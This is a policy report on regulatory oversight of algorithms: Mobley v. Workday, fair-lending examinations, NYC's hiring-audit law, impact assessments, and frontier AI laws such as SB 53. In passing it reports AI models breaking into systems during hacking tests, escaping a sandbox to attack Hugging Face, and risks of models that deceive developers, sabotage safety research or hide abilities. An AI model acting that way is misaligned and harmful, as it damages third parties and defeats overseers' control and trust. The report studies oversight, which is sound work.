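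Earnest, a student lender, settled with Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell. She alleged that its model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, that Earnest automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and that it failed to test its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires testing, written policies, and reports to her office. A frontier AI regulator would want to be able to charge a company with failing to test, because it could do so long before anyone was hurt, but it would need a law that made clear what the company should have tested for.

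### Nearly four years of *Mobley v. Workday*

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

Workday replied that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the suit in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. That July she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his theory that Workday was an employment agency. She kept the disparate-impact claims because the civil rights statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had given Workday the job of rejecting applicants. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's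 *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she relied on the number of rejections and their timing, since some had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his applying.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on a preliminary basis as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. By then four other plaintiffs over forty had joined Mobley. They told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that they had each applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview. Workday disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

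The plaintiffs then nearly stalled their own case. In January 2026, Lin said the evidence indicated that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In her January 14 order, Lin (2026) questioned whether they intended to invest the resources needed to finish gathering evidence. A regulator can also run short of resources, but it doesn't need a law firm to finance years of work in the hope of winning.

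Workday also challenged the legal basis of the age claim. HR Dive notes that federal appeals courts in two other regions have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. Lin allowed the claim anyway, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ended. In June she had also let the plaintiffs proceed with claims under California law and with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday says that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

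On November 10, Workday asked Lin to bar the plaintiffs from suing on behalf of everyone affected and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored them (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). If Workday wins, those people will have to sue one by one, and most probably won't. The hearing on the collective is set for March 9, 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates against anyone.

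### How far up the chain liability goes

*Mobley* matters beyond hiring because it concerns who is liable for software that one company builds and another uses. Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its software. If only employers were liable, applicants would have to sue them separately, and none of those employers could rewrite the software. SafeRent raised a similar defense, that it made no housing decisions and so fell outside the Fair Housing Act, but in 2023 the judge let the claim proceed.

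Chang argues that a vendor's liability should depend on how much of the decision its customer has handed over. A vendor whose software rejects people before anyone opens their files is the employer's agent. A company that sells a spreadsheet program is not an agent, even if an employer uses the program to filter out everyone over forty (Lin's example). Software that ranks applicants for a recruiter falls in between. Chang thinks its vendor becomes an agent if recruiters almost never override the ranking.

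Suppose a bank hires a recruitment firm that screens résumés with a frontier model rented from its developer. Under Chang's test, the firm would be the bank's agent because the bank has delegated screening to it. The developer probably would not be, because it has sold access to a general-purpose model and may not know that anyone is using it to screen applicants. If the developer sold its own AI hiring agent that rejected candidates, it would be in Workday's position. Developers that move from renting out models to selling software that does a whole job would therefore take on more of this liability.

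Chang excludes two kinds of developer from the theory. The first is a publisher of open-weight models, because an employer that downloads and runs a model has not delegated anything to its publisher. The second is a developer whose user makes the decision. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT had given a journalist information that he recognized as false within about an hour and a half.

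California has gone further than the federal courts. Its October 2025 employment regulations define an agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function, even through an automated system. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin held in the June ruling that Workday could be directly liable under California law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable.

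This theory doesn't reach most frontier risks because, under these statutes, the agent has to act for an employer. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital network is not an employer, so a victim would need an argument closer to *Neovi*, in which the court held a company responsible for a system that it knew fraudsters were using. Lin's reasoning about delegation may carry over, though. She saw nothing in the discrimination statutes that treats delegating a task to software differently from delegating it to a person. By the same logic, a developer whose model breaks into another company during a test should not escape liability just because the software chose the target.

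Chang argues that vendor liability would not cripple the software industry, because staffing agencies have faced it for decades and vendors and customers can agree by contract who will pay. Such contracts work for discrimination damages but work badly for a disaster whose cost exceeds everything the developer owns.

Workday's strongest argument against a group lawsuit is its claim that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them for itself. If that argument succeeds, a frontier developer whose customers write their own instructions and connect their own tools could make a stronger version of it. Regulators don't need to assemble a group of plaintiffs, so this objection would not stop an inspection.

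### Tests that lawyers keep secret

In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs in *Mobley* could not obtain what might be their best evidence. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests served to provide legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday could also advertise that it tested its software for bias without having to hand over the data.

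Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no legal right to demand them from the customers. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday. The plaintiffs obtained Workday's reports on the makeup of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire. Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing so that the results stay privileged.

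One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing can increase a firm's legal risk when the law doesn't require it. A company that faces only lawsuits has a reason to test privately or not at all, and the same would apply to a frontier developer's safety tests. Lenders, by contrast, have a reason to document their searches for fairer models, since they need records to show examiners.

### What 35 insiders said about lending inspections

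Examinations are confidential, so outsiders know little about how they affect lenders. Black and colleagues contacted more than 100 people who worked on discrimination testing in US finance and interviewed 35 of them. The interviewees' main roles were engineer (11), employee of an outside company such as a testing vendor (10), lawyer (7) and regulator (7). Four had experience in two of these roles.

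Everyone at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending unit, and all of these lenders had a required testing procedure. Lenders run statistical tests on a model's results and check its inputs for proxies. A former regulator said many keep lists of green, yellow and red variables. Green ones have a clear connection to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones are banned.

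Beyond this minimum, practices varied enormously. One engineer, who had also worked as a regulator, had hardly seen two institutions test for bias and search for alternatives in the same way. One company searched through as many alternative models as its budget allowed. Another trained one neural network against another, a more advanced technique that its engineer found far more effective than removing inputs one at a time. A lawyer at a third said the company often skipped statistical tests on ordinary credit models because it was confident it could justify those models as common practice. Companies also measured performance differently, some by accuracy and others by forecasting the dollars they would lose.

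Without detailed rules, companies that wanted to experiment could do so more easily, and the others had an excuse not to. When a model has a disparate impact, lenders often write a memo for the regulator that lists the variables, the test results, and any fairer model they rejected and why. The engineer who had worked as a regulator saw a large gap between showing effort and wanting to find a better model.

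Examiners also influenced which traits lenders left out of their testing. Lenders mostly tested for discrimination by race and sex, though the law protects other traits. One engineer said lenders had little interest in the others because regulators seemed satisfied.

The regulators said they could use their discretion to signal what they expected, but could not by themselves settle the dispute over whether lenders may use race data to make a model fairer. The former regulator doubted that profit was a good enough reason for a company to refuse any loss of accuracy, but conceded that weighing such risks was up to the companies.

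Most interviewees agreed that legal pressure drove the testing. One outside vendor said, "no one does this stuff out of the good and kindness of their heart." Black and colleagues concluded that examinations were the main driver, ahead of private lawsuits. A lawyer said their institution worried more about regulators because "we go through fair lending exams all the time." It searched for fairer models more to avoid an unpleasant exam than to avoid being sued, the lawyer said. An interviewee who knew the insurance industry, where such testing wasn't routine, thought insurers would not do it unless the law made them. Enforcement cases still helped, as when one fair-lending team used news of another lender's settlement to argue for stricter standards at its own company.

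### What the interviews leave open

Interviews are good evidence of how people explain their work but weak evidence about lending itself. Black and colleagues did not measure whether inspected lenders discriminate less than they otherwise would, and they could not have learned this by asking staff. Their sample also left out small institutions and state regulators, and they recruited many participants through their own contacts and referrals.

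The published quotations give fairly thin support for ranking examinations above lawsuits, since the most direct ones come from a single lawyer. The contrast with insurance comes from one interviewee. People who run compliance programs also have an interest in making them sound serious, but many volunteered unflattering details, such as skipped tests and searches meant mainly to impress the examiner, so self-flattery probably doesn't fully explain their accounts.

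Lending also differs from employment in ways other than inspection. Lenders know who repaid, while employers know little about how the people they rejected would have performed. Regulators also accepted a standard way to estimate race from names and addresses, which lenders could use in their testing. These advantages may explain some of what the interviewees credited to examiners.

### Inspectors inside an AI company

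If Congress let an agency inspect the few companies that train frontier models, its examiners would arrive on a schedule, whether or not anything had gone wrong. They could read the logs of every dangerous-capability evaluation, including unpublished ones, and rerun a sample. They could check that hacking tests were cut off from the internet, which might have caught the faulty setups behind Anthropic's break-ins before the models used them. They could ask staff why they had rejected a safeguard and compare the answer with records from that time. The agency would then give the company a list of problems with deadlines, and issue an order if the company ignored them.

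Fair-lending law covers companies that lend, but not vendors of credit scores. An inspection system that copied it exactly could examine the companies that use a frontier model but not the one that built it, so the law creating that system would have to name developers.

Two developers have agreed to a voluntary version. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the resident examiners who work inside the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

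OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is known for testing models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to see what happens inside models. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

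| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Statute | Agreement with the company | Agreements with the company |
| Access | The bank's affairs in general, with testimony under oath | Like an employee's, for six people | A scope agreed with each group |
| Reports | Confidential | Public, with narrow redactions | Public, with redactions and possible delays |
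| Power to force changes | Yes, through the agency | None | None |

The evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners in that the public can read their reports. Black and colleagues note that secrecy helps lenders speak candidly to regulators but keeps researchers and lawmakers from finding out what works. Even public reports can be heavily redacted, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research was.

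Anthropic's comparison is weakest on legal power. A bank that obstructs an examiner can face criminal charges, whereas an AI developer can let its agreement with evaluators lapse. The lenders in the study took examinations seriously because a poor result could lead to enforcement. METR's strongest sanction is a critical report, which may worry investors and customers but doesn't oblige the company to act. One discussion draft in Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies by law.

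Such a law would also have to deal with privilege. Workday's bias tests stayed secret partly because the company had never given them to a regulator, so a developer might resist sharing safety tests that plaintiffs could then demand. Congress has solved this problem for banks by letting them give privileged documents to their regulators without losing the privilege against everyone else.

An examiner of frontier AI would also lack the decades of loan records and the fairly clear legal standard that lending examiners had. Even in lending, companies under examination put in very different amounts of effort, so effort could vary even more among AI developers, at least until examiners set some expectations.

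Repeat contact is the easiest part to build. Lenders learned over many examinations what their regulators would accept. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's models and risk reports in 2026, and reviewers who stay inside the company should get better at noticing what a report leaves out. They may also grow sympathetic to the people they work beside, a long-standing concern about resident bank examiners.

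Even full legal access doesn't guarantee that regulators will act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time.

Inspections also depend on an agency's willingness to conduct them. The CFPB told its staff to stop bias examinations based only on statistical evidence before it removed disparate impact from its lending rule. The EEOC also changed course, filing a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024 and then withdrawing its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. Mobley's lawsuit continued. Chang argues that the withdrawal doesn't weaken the theory that Workday is an agent, because the theory relies on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent," which courts never had to defer to the EEOC to apply.

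## What audit mandates and impact assessments have produced

Few lawmakers have copied bank-style inspection for AI, and Black and colleagues describe it as almost completely absent from recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers have more often chosen audit mandates, which require a company to have an auditor test its system and often to publish the results. Others have chosen impact assessments, structured documents in which a developer or user describes a system's expected harms and safeguards. Both cost governments little because the company does most of the work. The new frontier AI laws also rely on documents that companies write about themselves. Those laws are too new to have much of a record, so the older mandates are the best guide to how they might perform.

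### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, is the best-studied audit mandate. It took effect in July 2023 after two delays. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool.

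The auditor reports an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The four-fifths rule uses the same comparison. The groups are defined by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. This can mislead when an employer interviews only the top 5 percent, because men and women could be equally likely to beat the median while almost everyone in the top 5 percent is a man.

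The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the audit and notice rules, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses the output to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

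### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list of 511, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned toward professional jobs. They then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

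Researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices, but only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers could not tell whether the small number of audits reflected widespread noncompliance, because nobody outside the companies knew how many were using a covered tool. If the 18 audits all came from companies using one, the compliance rate would be 90 percent if 20 of the 391 companies were covered, but only 9 percent if 200 were. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document breaks the law.

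If the students found no audit for an employer, the employer may lawfully have none, because it uses no such tool or gives the tool too little weight for the law to cover it. Or it may never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it has decided to hide. The students may also have missed the page with the audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere.

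Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. In a companion study, auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, though they benefit if people believe this. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. One employer had posted an audit with two low ratios, removed it before the study began, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

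Hiding an audit can also cost an employer less than publishing it. A single violation fined at the top daily rate costs $547,500 a year. A published audit with a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant's lawyer win far more than that, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that comply. Workday, by contrast, kept its bias tests out of the *Mobley* case by having its lawyers run them.

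### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every published audit. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. The city kept no public collection, and some employers had overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Of the 25 reports from 2023, they found 2024 successors for only 13.

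Researchers found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98 percent use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. That comparison probably overstates how many audits are missing, because some of this software only stores applications.

Fifty-three percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, while the Cornell study had nine low ratios in 386. Both findings can be true because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across many audits. The later collection was also much larger.

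Missing data is a worse problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, but 30 more applicants didn't state their sex. If all 30 were women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.69, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.15, if it selected them all.

Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. This is unlikely, since missing applicants rarely all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic makeup as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

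The law also lets an auditor use invented test data when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant result. About 16 percent of the reports used such data, and in one case the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit revealed nothing about the tool. An employer can also rely on pooled data from other companies that use the same software, even if the employer contributed little or no data itself. One auditor graded tools as passing various standards, including tools for which most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

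Most of these practices were legal. Better enforcement alone would not have prevented them.

### How the city enforced it

Enforcement was also poor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review that called the city's work on the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department in charge. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which performs audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement.

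The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. The Comptroller also found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, so neither could catch an employer that had published nothing.

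*Null Compliance* partly blames the law for giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller, however, concluded that the department could act on its own but rarely did. The department blamed limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way of finding violators without them, even though applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists.

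### Impact assessments in Canada and Europe

Canada's federal government imposed a similar duty on itself. Since 2019, a department has had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated decision system. The assessment is an online questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels. The top level covers scores above 75 percent, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Systems at higher levels face more requirements, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a 2023 amendment extended the rules to internal services and required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review before launch.

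Departments have published few assessments. The public register had 18 in April 2024, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*, and World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 that August. In November 2025 the government released a separate register of 409 AI systems at 42 departments and agencies.

The ratio of 22 to 409, about 5 percent, is not a compliance rate because the counts are 15 months apart, some of the 409 systems were still early projects, and many may play no part in decisions about anyone. Systems already in use also had until June 24, 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026). The denominator for a compliance rate is missing, as in New York City, but the Canadian government has the information to work it out. It could state in each register entry whether the system needed an assessment and, if not, why.

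Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read all 409 entries in the register and found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use. The entries described the technology but said little about staff training, uncertain results, or how much freedom employees had to disagree with a system. The researchers concluded that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They studied the entries rather than the systems, so a department could handle these matters well without recording them. A state audit found that New York City also relies on its agencies to report the AI tools they use (City & State New York, August 2026).

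The EU AI Act will impose a similar duty on public bodies, companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's credit or price their life or health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system, they must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. It must cover whom the system will affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what the organization will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a national regulator of the results. The duty was to begin on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027, so evidence about compliance is unlikely before 2028.

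### Colorado removes its assessments

Colorado repealed its impact assessment requirement before any company had to write one. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and would have mandated annual assessments. Legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which had been introduced 13 days earlier.

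Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops both the duty of care and the annual assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a developer must give its customers technical documentation that includes the system's known limitations. A company that uses the system must notify the people it uses the system to judge and, within 30 days of a decision against someone, explain in plain language what part the system played. That person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision. Companies must also keep records for three years. A company could meet these requirements without testing whether its system discriminates.

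Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, if the office considers a violation fixable, it must give the company 60 days to fix it before taking enforcement action. The duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). The attorney general's office published draft rules in August and a revised draft in October, and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this statement doesn't bind the office and gives businesses no firm basis for planning.

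Colorado did improve on New York City's test of which tools count. Its law covers a tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also begin on January 1, take a narrower approach. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they do not apply if a person who understands the output reviews it along with the other evidence and has authority to change the decision. The three tests can give different answers for the same large employer:

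| How the employer uses a candidate's score | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects low scorers and nobody looks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter reviews everything and weighs the score at 50 percent, the interview at 30 and references at 20 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A recruiter reviews everything and weighs the score at 30 percent, the interview at 40 and references at 30 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

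An employer can avoid New York City's law on automated hiring tools by lowering the weight given to a tool's score from 50 to 30 percent. An applicant would have no way to check whether the recruiter followed the new weights.

### The frontier counterparts

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State's RAISE Act in December 2025. Legislators later amended it to resemble SB 53, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. Its safety chapter covers only the makers of the most capable models.

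| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety documents | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who checks them | No required auditor; the attorney general can sue | No required auditor; a state office has oversight and the attorney general can sue | The EU AI Office, with outside evaluators testing models unless an exception applies |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
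| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it will use, how it protects the model's weights, and how it uses outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must follow its framework and publish a report with each new model. It must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

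The public doesn't see those summaries or the incident reports. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow, and OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face fell outside it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The EU code requires more than SB 53. Signatories must give the AI Office their framework and a detailed report on each model. Outside evaluators must test the model unless it is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The fines are also larger. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, a 3 percent fine is $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

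Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires annual audits by independent third parties, according to the Taiwanese news outlet SunMedia.

### The complaint against OpenAI

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Chief executive Sam Altman had said it was the first model to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this level required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in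 place before release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said it needed the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgment.

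The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the framework ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

Timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defense. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes and explains the change, so OpenAI could have adopted the narrower wording before the release. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a legislature could apply the same rule to safety frameworks. This would give companies a reason to write clearly, although they might also promise less.

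### Where frontier laws repeat the old faults

Frontier laws have largely fixed the problem of companies deciding for themselves whether a law covers them. A company can calculate its computing operations and revenue far more easily than it can determine how much weight a recruiter gives a score, and so few companies exceed the limits that a regulator could list them by name. But the OpenAI dispute shows that developers can still have discretion at the next step, when they decide whether a model has reached a risk level they defined themselves. The computing threshold could also miss a smaller model that efficient training has made dangerous.

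Frontier AI rules have partly fixed the problem of access. Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for audits, but most rent their software, so they and their auditors usually can't see the vendor's training data. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code place their duties on the developer, which has the model and its training data. Outside evaluators still see only what the developer lets them see, unless a law or code sets a minimum. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as a sign of adequate testing time for most risks. METR had 10 for its tests of Mythos 5.1.

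Auditor standards remain weak. New York City required auditors to be independent, but that didn't stop one auditor from using random numbers. Requiring "qualified" evaluators for frontier models has the same weakness unless someone defines the qualifications and checks the work. Frontier evaluators also lack an agreed formula like the impact ratio used in hiring audits.

Under Local Law 144 the employer chooses and pays its auditor, and a frontier developer usually chooses its evaluators. Governments can change this, according to good experimental evidence. In a two-year study in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution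 standard, and the factories cut their emissions. A frontier law could make developers pay into a similar fund, but random assignment would be harder because only a few groups can evaluate frontier models well.

Making sure that someone reads the documents is easier. New York City would have to search thousands of employers' websites, while a frontier regulator would receive reports from perhaps a dozen companies. Outsiders can also check public documents, as the Midas Project did when it compared OpenAI's framework with its conduct within days of the release. But they can't see the confidential summaries, so if California's emergency office doesn't read those carefully, no one outside the company will.

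The most serious fault that SB 53 repeats is the lack of a minimum standard. Local Law 144 requires an audit but permits any result, and SB 53 requires a safety framework but lets the developer choose the thresholds. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 requires little more than an honest description of "a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The EU is stricter, since the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks and the AI Office can order them to do more. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have set a minimum by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that ban, much as Colorado's replacement law removed the duty of reasonable care.

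## Staff, money and political control

A regulator needs officials who have the time to read what companies send and the freedom to act on it. Officials at the US agencies that enforce consumer-protection and civil rights law have less of both than they had in 2024.

### Five agencies since 2015

The table gives staff and budgets for fiscal years, which begin the previous October. Figures marked "about" are approximate.

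| Agency | Staff 2015 | Staff 2024 | Staff 2026 | Budget 2015 | Budget 2024 | Budget 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | 1,144 | 1,292 | 1,100 (requested) | $293 million | $426 million | $384 million |
| EEOC | 2,191 | 2,246 | 1,803 | $365 million | $455 million | $435 million |
| CFPB | about 1,500 | 1,758 | 1,174 | about $620 million (cap) | about $785 million (cap) | about $450 million (cap) |
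| Housing department's fair housing office | about 500 | 541 (2025) | 304 | about $68 million | $86 million (2025) | $68 million (proposed) |
| Justice Department's civil rights division | about 700 | 734 | 353 | about $145 million | $182 million | $108 million |

The five agencies had about 6,570 staff in 2024 and 4,730 in 2026, a fall of 28 percent. The fall since 2015 is smaller, because most of them grew between 2015 and 2024. The FTC is only about 4 percent smaller than it was in 2015, and the EEOC is 18 percent smaller. Prices have risen by roughly 40 percent since then, so the EEOC's budget buys about 15 percent less. Both agencies had been shrinking long before 2015. The EEOC had 3,390 employees in 1980, and the FTC had 1,746 in 1979.

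These counts measure different things. The FTC, the EEOC and the housing department (HUD) use full-time equivalents, which average the work done over a year. The fair housing office used 541 full-time equivalents in 2025 but had only 313 people at the end of the year, according to HUD's *Program Offices Salaries and Expenses Overview*. The Justice Department counts authorized posts, some of which are always vacant.

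The FTC is the least damaged. It requested $383.6 million in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, and Congress gave it that amount. For 2027 it has requested $426.7 million and 1,183 staff. It can still win large cases. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists 40 consumer-protection complaints filed in federal court in 2025 and a settlement in which Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty over Prime subscriptions.

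The EEOC has fewer employees to do the same work. It received 88,201 discrimination charges in 2025, almost as many as in 2024. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), the agency predicts that it will resolve 93,468 charges in 2026. That is about 52 per employee, up from 39 in 2024. Better software may explain some of the increase, but staff can also resolve charges faster by investigating them less, and a brief investigation rarely uncovers a biased hiring model. The White House has requested $455 million for the agency in 2027, while House Republicans have proposed $379.5 million (Bloomberg Government, *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC*, 2026).

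### Paid but not working

The CFPB's headcount is an unreliable guide to what the agency can do. The bureau had 1,758 employees in 2024 and 1,174 this spring, and the administration wants to cut it to 556, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). Its money comes from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual appropriation. In 2025 Congress lowered the cap on that funding from 12 to 6.5 percent of the Fed's 2009 expenses, adjusted for inflation, a cut of about 46 percent according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (2026).

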